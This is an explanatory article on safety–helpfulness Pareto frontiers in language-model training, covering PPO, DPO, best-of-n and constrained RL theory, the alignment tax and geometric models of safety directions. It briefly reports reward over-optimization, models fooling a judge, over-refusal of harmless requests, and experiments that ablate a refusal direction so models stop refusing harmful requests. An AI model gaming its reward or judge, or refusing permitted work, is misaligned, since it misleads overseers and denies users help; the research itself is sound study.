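# Comparing Safety–Helpfulness Pareto Frontiers Across Optimizers, Compute Budgets and Data Quality

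## What a safety–helpfulness frontier is and what it means for one to move

Developers train language models to give people what they ask for and to avoid helping anyone do harm. When a model's score on a test of one goal rises, its score on a test of the other often falls. A safety–helpfulness frontier is the set of best combinations of the two scores that a group of models has reached. Researchers compare the frontiers that different training methods, amounts of computation or grades of data produce to find out whether better training would have avoided the drop.

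Suppose a user asks which strategies car thieves find most effective. A full answer, with tools and the order of steps, would help a thief as much as a worried car owner. A refusal would put nobody at risk but would also help nobody. A broad overview of commonly known methods lies in between, because it tells the owner what to guard against while teaching a thief little. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) uses this request to explain the policy behind OpenAI's GPT-5, which permits the overview but rules out responses that would materially lower the barrier to the crime.

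A partial answer can still be unsafe. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of 115 tasks and found that high-level answers to the ambiguous versions were often unsafe, since an abstract answer can reveal mechanisms and weak points. Models did much better when they turned the request into a safer task and answered that one concretely. For the car question, the safer task might be explaining how to secure a car.

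### The two scores and the frontier

In every study, researchers have to specify which test, reward model or judge defines the safety and helpfulness scores. Yuan and colleagues had a language model mark each response 1 for safe or 0 for unsafe, and separately grade its helpfulness from 1 to 4. They averaged helpfulness over the safe responses only. Uppaal and colleagues used similar grades but rescaled helpfulness to 0–1 and multiplied it by the safety mark, so unsafe responses scored 0.

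The way unsafe responses are counted can greatly change a model's helpfulness score. Suppose a model answers 100 requests, 60 of them safely with a helpfulness of 0.8 and 40 unsafely with a helpfulness of 1.0. Its safety score is 0.60. Its helpfulness is 0.88 averaged over all responses, 0.80 averaged over only the safe ones, and 0.48 if unsafe responses count as zero. The choice of requests also matters, because a study that tests only dangerous ones will miss over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

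One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. The Pareto frontier of a set of models consists of those that no other model in the set dominates. Here are five invented models, with scores out of 100:

| Model | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 40 |
| B | 88 | 62 |
| C | 80 | 58 |
| D | 70 | 75 |
| E | 70 | 71 |

B beats C on both scores, so C drops out. D and E are equally safe, but D is more helpful, so E drops out too. A, B and D form the frontier. The scores alone do not rank these three. Whoever deploys the model has to decide, for example, whether the 18 points of safety between B and D are worth 13 points of helpfulness.

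Researchers usually obtain such a row of models from a sweep, a series of runs that differ in only one setting. The obvious setting to vary is the weight that training puts on safety, but others also work. *SAHOO* (2026), which concerns the trade-off between capability and drift away from alignment, treats different stopping rules and constraint strengths as producing different points on a frontier. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) takes six checkpoints (saved states of the model) from each of two training methods and draws one frontier per method. That study steered a model's values and did not measure safety against helpfulness, but a safety–helpfulness frontier is constructed in the same way.

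### Objectives and optimizers

The objective, which the model is trained to maximize, combines the rewards or preference labels, their weights, and the penalty for drifting from the starting point. Much of it comes from human comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to score responses so that the difference between two scores predicts the choice (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Under the usual formula, the chance that people prefer the first response is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is its score minus the second response's score. The chance is 50% when d is 0 and about 73% when d is 1.

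Training then looks for the model π that maximizes

average reward − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is the reference model, usually the model after it has been trained to imitate human-written answers. KL divergence measures how far π's distribution of responses has moved from that of π₀. To compute it, one takes responses from π, divides the probability that π gives each response by the probability that π₀ gives it, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero if the two models behave identically. The coefficient τ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. To train for both safety and helpfulness, one can use a weighted sum as the reward, w · safety + (1 − w) · helpfulness. Varying w traces a frontier.

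The penalty exists because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes the reward signal as at best a proxy and over-optimization as the resulting danger, since the model may learn to produce responses that score well without being good. Some studies therefore train on a proxy reward and use a more trusted score, the gold reward, only for evaluation.

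"Optimizer" here means the whole procedure that pursues the objective. Four procedures recur.

Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged. It samples n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. A larger n optimizes the reward more strongly but requires more sampling for every answer.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The model writes responses, a reward model scores them, and PPO makes the better-scoring ones more probable while limiting how much each update changes the model. PPO is on-policy, meaning the model learns from responses it currently produces.

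Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on fixed pairs of better and worse responses, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the better response relative to that of the worse one, measuring both against the reference model. Standard DPO is off-policy, meaning the responses were collected before training, possibly from other models.

Constrained RL treats helpfulness and safety as separate aims, maximizing helpfulness while holding expected harm under a set limit. It typically does this by raising the penalty on harm whenever the model exceeds the limit and lowering it when the model is well below. Training with different limits traces a frontier. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, suggested constrained optimization as a future direction for RLHF.

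Some of these procedures have the same best solution under idealized assumptions. With finite data and computation, they can stop at different solutions, and we can then learn something about the training by comparing their frontiers.

### Moving along a frontier and moving it outward

If training puts more weight on safety, it may yield B instead of D. The new model is safer and less helpful, but the frontier hasn't changed, so this is movement along the frontier. To move the frontier outward, a new model has to dominate one of the old frontier models. A sixth model scoring 88 for safety and 70 for helpfulness would do this, because it would be as safe as B and eight points more helpful. A and D would stay on the frontier, so it would move only in the middle.

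Hypervolume summarizes a frontier in one number, the area between it and a fixed poor reference point. With that point at zero on both scores, A, B and D cover 6,646 of a possible 10,000, and the sixth model raises this to 6,790. However, a denser sweep can increase hypervolume without producing a model that dominates any on the old frontier. For example, a model at 79 and 69 dominates none of A, B and D, but adding it to those three would raise the hypervolume to 6,709 just by filling the gap between B and D.

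Both kinds of movement appear in *BSO* (2026). Plain supervised fine-tuning preserves helpfulness but stays weak on safety, while three earlier safety methods improve safety but lose some helpfulness. The paper's own method is above and to the right of this trade-off on both base models. Because it also trains on a different objective, the plot doesn't show whether the improvement comes from better optimization or a better objective.

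A frontier also moves outward when one score rises and the other stays level. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) kept a base of safety data fixed and added up to 5,000 synthetic examples. The harmlessness rate stayed above 97% while the helpfulness win rate rose to as much as 73%. The additions changed both the amount and the kind of data, so the gain is hard to attribute to either one.

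### The diagnostic rule

A comparison can change the optimizer, the amount of compute or the quality of the data while keeping the objective, the starting model and the two tests fixed. If the frontier moves outward, at least part of the old trade-off was an artifact that better optimization, more capacity or better data would remove. If it doesn't move, the trade-off is more likely to be a genuine conflict, one that would remain even for the best possible model because the two scores reward incompatible responses.

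The car-thief request illustrates how a trade-off can be an artifact of training. Suppose the full answer scores 0 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, the refusal scores 1 and 0, and the overview scores 1 and 0.6. A model that has learned only to answer in full or refuse can only mix the two. If it answers in full half the time, it averages 0.5 on each score, and every other mixture lies on the same straight line, so its developers would see a one-for-one trade-off. Yet the overview earns the highest weighted reward for any safety weight w between about 0.29 and 1, so the trade-off arises because training failed to find the overview, not because of the objective. A training run that found it would move the frontier outward without any change to the objective.

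If the user adds that he plans to steal a neighbour's car tonight, any response that helps with the request also helps with the theft, so no optimizer will find one that scores well on both safety and helpfulness. Real test sets contain both kinds of request, so the tradeoff along a single frontier can be partly an artifact and partly a genuine conflict, in proportions that depend on the mix. Uppaal and colleagues excluded malicious requests from their measure of worst-case usefulness because such requests, by design, often allow little safe help.

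Fixing the objective makes it possible to attribute gains in both scores to better training. If the objective changes as well, a dominating model still proves that the two scores could go higher together, but not that weak training held them down, because the overview may have counted as a failed refusal under the old objective. Cleaning preference data is an awkward case because the labels are part of the objective. It counts as a change in data quality only to the extent that the cleaned labels record the same judgements more accurately.

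Calling a frontier the limit is a claim about every model that anyone could have trained under the given conditions, so one clean improvement under those conditions is enough to refute it. An improvement is clean if it is measured with the same tests and objective, is larger than the variation between runs, and does not come from the new model learning to fool a judge. A failed attempt to improve on the frontier is much weaker evidence that it was the limit. Ten optimizers may all fail for a shared reason, such as a base model that is too small or training data with no good partial answers.

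*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a failure of this kind in models that act through software tools. No training configuration gave a clear Pareto improvement, not even training for both scores at once, although the DPO data included models that did well on both. Training missed a better point that the experimenters already knew about. The simple strategy of gathering information and then offering the user clear options, without acting, usually scored perfectly for safety and highly for helpfulness.

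Repeated failures to move a frontier outward are evidence that it is a real limit, especially when the attempts are strong and differ from one another. Proving the limit requires an argument that no response could do well on both scores. A successful outward move shows that the earlier frontier was not the limit, but leaves open how much of the remaining trade-off is an artifact.

### The alignment tax

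The question grew out of a debate about the alignment tax, defined broadly on the EA Forum as the additional cost of making an AI system aligned, relative to an unaligned one. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between finding ways to pay the tax, for instance by persuading or coordinating developers, and reducing it through better methods. Moving a safety–helpfulness frontier outward is one way to reduce the tax.

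In experiments, the term came to refer more narrowly to the capability a model loses through alignment training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the pretrained model's score on a general test suite minus its score after safety training. Amanda Askell and colleagues used the term early on, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), and found little tax on large models. Ouyang and colleagues found one a few months later when they trained GPT-3 with PPO to follow instructions. The model's scores fell on several public benchmarks, including the reading tests SQuAD and DROP and a French–English translation task.

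They tried two remedies. Raising the KL penalty, which holds the model closer to its starting point, reduced reward significantly and never fully restored the SQuAD and DROP scores. Mixing in updates on the original pretraining text worked better. At one strength, it reversed the losses on both tests with very little loss of reward, though the finished models still trailed GPT-3 on these tests and on translation. The mix added a term to the objective, so this wasn't a clean test of an optimizer, but it is good evidence that much of the alignment tax under plain PPO was avoidable.

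The resulting models, called InstructGPT, were not trained to be harmless and followed harmful instructions in most cases. Their tax was therefore a loss of general capability rather than helpfulness given up for safety. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, examined both in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. After training, scores on general benchmarks fell severely for small models but improved or held level for models of 13 and 52 billion parameters. The researchers collected separate human preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness, and wrote that the two "often stand in opposition to each other". As far as they knew, nobody had explicitly studied that tension before.

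## What theory says different optimizers can reach with the same objective

Under ideal conditions, PPO, DPO and constrained RL produce the same model if they start from the same reference model and pursue the same objective. If they do and their frontiers still differ, at least one ideal condition has failed. Best-of-n produces a different model even under ideal conditions, but one that is almost as good by one common measure.

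A toy example makes this concrete. Suppose a model can respond to a dangerous request in only three ways:

| Response | Probability in the reference model | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful full answer | 0.60 | 1 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0.38 | 0 | 1 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.02 | 0.8 | 1 |

With equal weights on the two scores, the reward is 0.5 for the full answer, 0.5 for the refusal and 0.9 for the partial answer. The reference model averages 0.40 for safety and 0.62 for helpfulness, and it almost never gives the best response.

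### The optimum of a reward with a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the objective is the average reward r(y) of the model's responses minus τ · KL(π ‖ π₀). (Most papers write β for τ.) The model that maximizes it is

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) / Z.

Dividing by Z, the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) over all responses, makes the probabilities add up to one. The best model is therefore the reference model with each response made more or less likely according to its reward.

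To see why, take logarithms and rearrange the formula into r(y) = τ log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + τ log Z. Substituting this for the reward shows that, for any model π,

objective = τ log Z − τ · KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term is the same for every model. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only if π equals π\*. So only π\* maximizes the objective, and any other model scores lower by τ times its divergence from π\*.

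In the toy example, the optimal policy gives the partial answer 13% of the time at τ = 0.2, 53% at τ = 0.1 and 98% at τ = 0.05. Even a perfect optimizer would reach only 53% at τ = 0.1, because always giving the partial answer would mean a KL divergence of log 50, or about 3.9, and the resulting penalty of 0.39 would cancel almost all of the 0.4 gained in reward. The harm that remains at τ = 0.1 comes from the penalty and from how rarely the reference model gives the partial answer. A smaller τ or a better reference model would reduce it, but a better optimizer would not.

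The formula also implies that a response with zero probability in the reference model has zero probability in the optimum, whatever its reward. Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, but they can give a good response a probability so low that the effect is the same.

### Why PPO and DPO share this target

To reach π\*, developers usually fit a reward model to human comparisons and then run PPO against it. Liu and colleagues describe the KL-penalized objective as the target and PPO as a practical algorithm for approximately reaching it.

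Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, did away with the separate reward model by using the rearranged formula, which expresses the reward through the optimal model. The term τ log Z is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts one response's reward from another's. The chance that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is then 1/(1 + e^−d), with

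d = τ log(π\*(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − τ log(π\*(y₂)/π₀(y₂)).

DPO replaces π\* with the model being trained and adjusts that model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. This is the same calculation as fitting a reward model, except that the reward is τ log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

In the toy example, the partial answer's reward is 0.4 higher than the refusal's, so people who judge by the weighted reward prefer it about 60% of the time. To match that rate at τ = 0.1, DPO has to make the partial answer about 55 times as likely relative to the refusal as it was in the reference model. That raises the ratio of their probabilities from 0.05 to 2.9, the same ratio as in π\*.

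*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO reach the same optimum if comparisons are unlimited, optimization is exact, the reward model can represent the true reward, and the language model can represent the optimal policy π\*. The comparisons must also cover the responses. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that matching the compared pairs determines the whole distribution only if a chain of comparisons links all the responses to a prompt.

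### When DPO departs from the shared optimum

Yang and colleagues add a condition on the reference model. Take a pair in which people prefer one response, and let δ be the logarithm of the preferred response's probability divided by the other's. If the difference in reward is Δr, the shared optimum has

δ\* = δ₀ + Δr/τ,

where δ₀ is the reference model's value. The condition is that δ₀ > −Δr/τ for every pair in the data. If a pair violates it, δ\* is zero or negative, so even the optimal model doesn't favour the response that people prefer.

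The reference model gives the full, harmful answer 30 times as often as the partial answer, so δ₀ is −3.4. At τ = 0.1, the reward adds 4 to δ₀, and the optimum favours the partial answer. At τ = 0.2, the reward adds only 2, and the optimum gives the full answer four times as often as the partial one.

Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and RLHF optimize equivalent objectives if and only if the condition holds. To prove the "only if" part, they show that raising δ from its value at π\* would lower DPO's loss, but they count only the labels in which the better response wins. In the preference model that both methods assume, the worse response sometimes wins, in this case 40% of the time. When the data include those labels in the right proportion, DPO's loss is lowest at exactly δ₀ + Δr/τ, whether that number is positive or negative. Yang and colleagues concede in their appendix that the algebra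 behind DPO holds for either sign.

One-sided labels are the main cause of the difference between the two methods. When each pair appears once, with the better response as the winner, DPO's loss keeps falling however large δ becomes, even for pairs that satisfy the condition. Only early stopping, or similar pairs with the opposite label, will limit δ. PPO with an accurate reward model would stop at δ\*.

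The condition is still useful as a warning about the reference model. Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of the pairs in a standard preference dataset violated it when Llama-3-8B-Instruct was the reference and τ = 0.1. The average shift from the reward, Δr/τ, was only 0.20, while δ₀ had a standard deviation of 46.69 across pairs.

They also note that each pair's influence on the model during DPO training depends on δ − δ₀. This influence weakens as the model improves on the reference, even if the model still favours the worse response, so training can slow down while many pairs are still ranked wrongly. When they trained the reference model on rejected responses before running DPO, DPO reached length-controlled win rates of only 15–17% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of conversational answers, while their own method reached 24–28%. But their method adds a term that directly rewards favouring the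 response labelled as better, so the improvement doesn't show that DPO failed to optimize its own objective.

### What best-of-n reaches

Best-of-n has no τ, and the number of samples determines how far it moves from the reference model. Let F(y) be the probability that a sample from the reference model scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than y only if all n samples do, which has probability F(y)ⁿ. If no two responses have the same reward, the probability that best-of-n returns y is therefore

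F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ,

as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*.

If there are very many responses and each is very unlikely, one can treat the rewards as continuous. Best-of-n then multiplies the probability of a response by n · Qⁿ⁻¹, where Q is the share of reference samples that score below it. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the returned responses. The average of log Q is −1/n, so the divergence is

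log n − (n − 1)/n.

Beirami and colleagues prove that this expression is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. The error can be large when the model has few plausible responses. With two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. Published curves that use the formula therefore overstate how far best-of-n drifts from the reference model.

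The win rate is the chance that a best-of-n response beats one fresh sample from the reference model. Each of the n + 1 independent samples is equally likely to be the best, so the group of n contains the best with probability n/(n + 1). For n = 16, the win rate is 94% and the divergence is at most 1.84.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, compared this with the highest win rate any model can achieve at the same divergence. The model that achieves it has the form of π\*, with the rank Q in place of the reward. Best-of-n's win rate is within one percentage point of that model's at n = 2, where the difference is largest. This result also assumes continuous rewards.

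In the toy example, best-of-n finds the partial answer with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The full answer and the refusal have the same reward, so the choice between them is random.

| Setting, with equal weights | Partial answer | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 2% | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Optimum at τ = 0.2 | 13% | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Best-of-16 | 28% | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Optimum at τ = 0.1 | 53% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
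| Best-of-128 | 92% | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Optimum at τ = 0.05 | 98% | 0.99 | 0.80 |

All six settings lie on one line. Best-of-16 gives the same probabilities as the KL-penalized optimum at τ = 0.14, and best-of-128 gives the same probabilities as the optimum at τ = 0.06. Both scores rise together along the line because the model replaces harmful answers and refusals with better responses. A developer who had tried only small values of n might have concluded that the reference model's trade-off was fixed.

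Without the partial answer, the two remaining responses have the same reward, so the average reward stays at 0.5 however large n is. Changing the weights only moves the model along the same one-for-one line as in the car-thief example, and PPO and DPO would also stay on that line.

Best-of-n can be near-optimal in win rate and still reach a different balance of safety and helpfulness from PPO. If the weight on safety rises to 0.6, the refusal beats the full answer. Best-of-16 then almost never returns the full answer, since all 16 samples would have to be full answers. It mostly refuses, so it scores 1.00 for safety and 0.22 for helpfulness. The KL-penalized optimum with the same weight and the same divergence scores 0.88 and 0.46. A user would notice the difference immediately, even though the weighted rewards are close, at 0.69 and 0.71.

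Neither point dominates the other. Best-of-16 at this weight gives the same probabilities as the KL-penalized optimum with a safety weight of 0.81 and τ = 0.075, so it is at a different position on the same frontier that the other optimizers can reach. This is a reason to compare whole sweeps, since a single run of each method at the same weight can make methods on the same frontier appear to differ in quality.

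### Why a constraint amounts to a weight

With the usual KL penalty and a lower limit c on average safety, constrained RL maximizes

average helpfulness − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to average safety ≥ c.

The Lagrangian replaces the limit with a term, λ · (average safety − c), added to the quantity being maximized, where λ ≥ 0. For a fixed λ, the λc part doesn't depend on the model, so dropping it leaves a weighted sum of helpfulness and safety with a KL penalty. Dividing by 1 + λ gives the familiar form, with weight w = λ/(1 + λ) on safety and a KL coefficient of τ/(1 + λ).

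When any distribution of responses is allowed, every safety limit has a corresponding λ. Any two models can be combined by flipping a coin to decide which of them answers. The mixture's safety and helpfulness are the averages of the two models' scores, and its KL divergence is at most the average of theirs. The frontier of penalized helpfulness against safety is therefore concave, so at every point on it one can draw a straight line that touches the frontier and has no attainable model beyond it. The slope of the line gives λ. The argument requires at least one allowed model that strictly exceeds the safety limit. Gui and colleagues rely on the same kind of duality when they replace a fixed KL divergence with a penalty.

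In the toy example, suppose τ = 0.1 and safety must be at least 0.90, which allows the harmful answer up to 10% of the time. The Lagrange multiplier for this constraint is λ = 0.76. A weighted sum with w = 0.43 and a KL coefficient of 0.057 has the same optimum, which scores 0.90 for safety and 0.82 for helpfulness. In methods such as Safe RLHF, λ is the adjustable penalty on harm.

If one team sweeps the limit c and another sweeps the weight w, both at τ = 0.1, they will trace different curves, because a positive λ weakens the KL penalty relative to the rest of the constrained objective and so allows more drift. One curve could lie outside the other even if each optimizer fully optimized its objective.

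Without any KL penalty, the match between the constraint and the weight is looser. At λ = 0.2, the full answer and the partial answer have the same weighted sum, so every mixture of the two maximizes it, and the constraint is needed to select the mixture that meets the limit.

### What breaks in real networks

A network of fixed size can't represent every distribution of responses. It may be unable to imitate a coin flip between two other networks, so its frontier can have dents. Suppose that model B in the earlier table of five invented models had scored 45 for helpfulness instead of 62. B would stay on the frontier because no other model would dominate it. But at B's safety score of 88, a mixture of A and D would average about 50 for helpfulness, so no weighting of the two scores would make B the best choice. Constrained RL could still select B by requiring a safety score of at least 88.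 It can therefore reach points on a dented frontier that a sweep of weights will always skip.

Limited capacity also separates PPO from DPO, in a direction that depends on which model is too weak. Shi and colleagues analyze this for unlimited data:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Language model can represent π\*** | Same optimum | DPO at least as good |
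| **Language model cannot** | Two-stage RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

If only the language model is too weak, the two-stage method still learns the correct reward and then searches for the best model the network can express. DPO searches for the network that best predicts people's choices, which may be a different one. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) expresses DPO's misfit as a sum over compared pairs, each weighted by how often it appears in the data. The result of training a limited network with DPO can therefore depend on which comparisons the researchers collected. If only the reward model is too weak, PPO optimizes a distorted reward, while DPO avoids this problem because it doesn't use a separate reward model.

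The network's task is also harder under DPO. A reward model only has to score finished responses, but a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it has to account for how well the possible continuations would turn out, which depends on the reference model as well as the reward. Shi and colleagues built a two-token problem in which the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, the error of a well-chosen reward estimator is proportional to k log d / n, while DPO's is proportional to d/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, the second rate is about 14 times the first, ignoring constants. The reward estimator directly exploits the fact that few features matter, so the example shows that a large gap is possible, but not how large the gap usually is.

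They tested the predictions on GPT-2 Large, a small model by current standards, using another model's harmlessness score as the true reward. RLHF did better than online DPO, which trains on fresh responses, when half of the language model's layers were frozen, but online DPO did better when the reward model was deliberately weakened. These runs measured only one score, so they don't trace a safety–helpfulness frontier, but they confirm that neither method is better in general.

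Coverage can fail even if the networks are large enough. When the reference model in the toy example supplies two responses per prompt for people to compare, only about 4% of the pairs contain the partial answer and a different response. If a small dataset contains no such pairs, DPO learns only that people are indifferent between full answers and refusals. PPO could still sample the partial answer, but 16 samples would miss it 72% of the time. If its probability were 1 in 10,000, best-of-n would need about 6,900 samples to have a 50% chance of finding it.

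### How to read a gap between optimizers

Two frontiers can differ for three reasons. One optimizer may not have converged, it may never have encountered the responses that the other found, or the two may have had different objectives in practice.

PPO and DPO have different objectives even when a study trains both on the same preference labels. PPO maximizes the score from a reward model fitted to those labels, while DPO optimizes the reward implied by its own network. Shi and colleagues note that, with exact optimization, each method produces the best possible model for its own reward, so any difference between the models reflects the quality of the two rewards. Best-of-n and PPO are easier to compare in this respect because both can use the same reward model.

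The shortfall formula can help explain why one trained model has better safety and helpfulness scores than another. The comparison uses each model's value on the shared objective, which is its average reward minus τ times its KL divergence, with the same reward for both. If the model with the better scores also has the higher objective value, the other model has more room to improve on the objective, because of incomplete training, poor coverage or a network that is too weak. If it has a lower objective value but a higher average reward, its better scores came with more drift than the penalty justifies. In the toy example at τ = 0.1, best-of-128 beats the optimum on both scores but reaches only 0.53 on the objective, against the optimum's 0.57. If the better-scoring model has a lower objective value and its average reward is no higher, the tests measure something that the reward doesn't.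 The check depends on an accurate KL estimate, and Gui and colleagues warn that KL is hard to estimate from samples. In their experiments, it failed to reflect large changes in response length.

Different optimizers can reach the same frontier because they share a reference model that lacks coverage of some useful responses. If the reference model never gives a partial answer, for example, best-of-n, PPO, DPO and constrained RL would all reach the same frontier. A reference model that sometimes gave that answer would move all four frontiers outward.

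## What theory says no optimizer can remove

A trade-off between safety and helpfulness may remain even with a perfect optimizer. The model may represent the two goals in overlapping ways, the training data may contain contradictory answers, or harmless and hazardous requests may be too hard to tell apart. Each possibility has its own recent theory.

### Safety and capability as directions

At each layer, a language model represents a text as a list of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and a capability to another, with an angle α between them. When training moves the point, the safety gain ΔS is how far it moves along the safety direction, and the capability change ΔC is how far it moves along the capability direction. The capability can be any smooth score,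 so it could be helpfulness.

The shift's length cannot exceed a budget B, which Young derives from the KL penalty. For small shifts, KL divergence grows with the square of the length, so doubling B requires about four times the divergence.

A shift of ΔC along the capability direction changes safety by ΔC cos α. By Pythagoras, this leaves a length of √(B² − ΔC²) for movement at right angles to the capability direction, and each unit of that movement adds at most sin α to safety. The frontier is therefore

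ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

With B = 1, the greatest possible safety gain is 1 at every angle, but its effect on capability varies:

| Angle α | Capability change at the greatest safety gain | Safety gain with capability unchanged | Tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | +1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 60° | +0.50 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 120° | −0.50 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 180° | −1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

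At 90°, training can use the whole budget for safety without affecting capability. The safest model loses capability at 120° and gains some at 60°.

The tax rate τ in the last column is cos² α. With several capabilities, it is the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the span of the capability directions. Training can improve safety by at most B√(1 − τ) while leaving every capability unchanged.

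Squaring cos α removes its sign, so the tax rate doesn't distinguish cooperation from conflict. Young describes α = 0 as an unavoidable trade-off, but the formula then reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together. The description fits α = 180°, which has the same tax rate. Young allows for a "negative tax", where a gain in capability adds to safety, but recognizing it requires the sign of cos α.

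The same equation covers two alignment goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, when training must leave some capability, such as reasoning, unchanged. If reasoning overlaps positively with one goal and negatively with the other, Young concludes that holding it fixed improves the trade-off between the goals. This is true only if each gain is measured relative to the largest gain the restriction still allows. Suppose the goals are at right angles and overlap with reasoning by +0.5 and −0.5. Holding reasoning fixed narrows the effective angle between them to about 71°, but the largest equal gain on both stays at 0.71B. A restriction can't make any new model attainable, so it can't move the true frontier outward at the same budget. It could still help an optimizer that would otherwise miss the frontier.

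### The part of the tax that shrinks with model width

Some overlap may come from the tasks themselves. Young suggests that persuasive writing and manipulation both depend on modelling the reader's beliefs, so no change to the model would separate them. Other overlap is incidental. A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so even unrelated directions can't all be at right angles. Young splits the tax rate accordingly:

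τ ≈ τ₀ + m′/d.

The irreducible part, τ₀, is the sum of the squared overlaps that the tasks impose. The packing part, m′/d, comes from m′ capabilities that overlap with safety only incidentally. If their directions are random, each has an average squared overlap of 1/d with the safety direction, because the squares of a unit vector's d coordinates sum to one.

For 100 such capabilities, the packing part is 0.024 at d = 4,096 and 0.006 at d = 16,384. This decrease assumes that m′ stays the same. If the wider model had 400 incidental capabilities instead of 100, its packing part would be 0.024.

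Even the larger tax rate, 0.024, reduces the safety gain available without losing capability by only about 1%. A 10% reduction at a width of 4,096 would take almost 780 incidental capabilities. If the random-packing model is roughly right, a severe trade-off at this width probably has some other cause.

As a test, Young proposes training a family of models of increasing width and plotting the tax for each task against d. If the tax falls roughly as 1/d, the overlap is incidental and scaling should remove it. If it levels off above zero, the overlap is intrinsic and only a change of objective would help. Young expects the overlap to be incidental for arithmetic and translation, and intrinsic for persuasive writing and chemistry.

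The test would be hard to run on single tasks because the expected incidental overlap for one task is only 0.00024 at a width of 4,096 and 0.00006 at 16,384. Under random packing, the overlap also varies between tasks by more than its average. Experimenters would need many tasks and very accurate estimates of the directions. Wider models usually have more parameters and training data, so experimenters would have to control for both. Because the tax is squared, it could also level off for a task that helps safety.

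Dividing scores by width can't replace this test, because dividing two scores by the same number can create a positive correlation by itself. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) divides scores by width and finds that negative correlations between them turn positive in five model families, in one case from −0.989 to +0.963.

### How well the geometry holds up

Young shows that the theory fits several earlier findings, but calls these connections retrospective and notes that any model with an adjustable angle would fit the findings about as well. For example, *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that low-rank safety training, which restricts updates to a few directions, preserves general performance. Young calculates that a rank-8 update in 4,096 dimensions should affect about 0.2% of a randomly placed capability, and compares this with an observed loss of less than 1%. The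 similarity is weak evidence, because the first number is a share of a direction's squared length and the second is a change in test scores.

A stronger test would measure the angles first and then predict which tasks will suffer most. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports very uneven losses after a variant of DPO in a 4-billion-parameter model: an extraction task stayed within 5 points, a JSON task lost little, and a routing task got much worse. Different angles could produce this pattern, but the study didn't measure them, so it supports the theory only loosely.

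The assumption of a single safety direction has mixed support. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that removed one refusal direction from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The models then refused almost no harmful requests on two kinds of safety test, but in categories unrelated to safety they still refused about 30–50% of the requests they had refused before. Results also depend on which direction is used. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), two methods of finding a refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B led to different balances between safety and over-refusal, and one method did as well as or better than the other at every strength tested.

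In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for directions specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models. They fine-tuned the models on a mixture of mathematics problems and harmful examples, then removed the part of the update along the main directions of the original alignment training. Harmfulness fell, but so did accuracy in mathematics, and removing random directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate. Such an overlap is compatible with Young's theory, but the result casts doubt on Young's suggestion that safety is nearly at right angles to most capabilities in current models.

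The theory is also local, since it assumes that the directions that matter for safety stay fixed while the model changes. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzes fine-tuning that starts at right angles to those directions. If the curvature of the task's loss bends training towards them, the drift grows at least as fast as the square of training time, and the damage to safety grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. Doubling a short run could then make the damage 16 times as large. The proof assumes this bending, so it shows how an initially harmless update can become harmful but not how often that happens.

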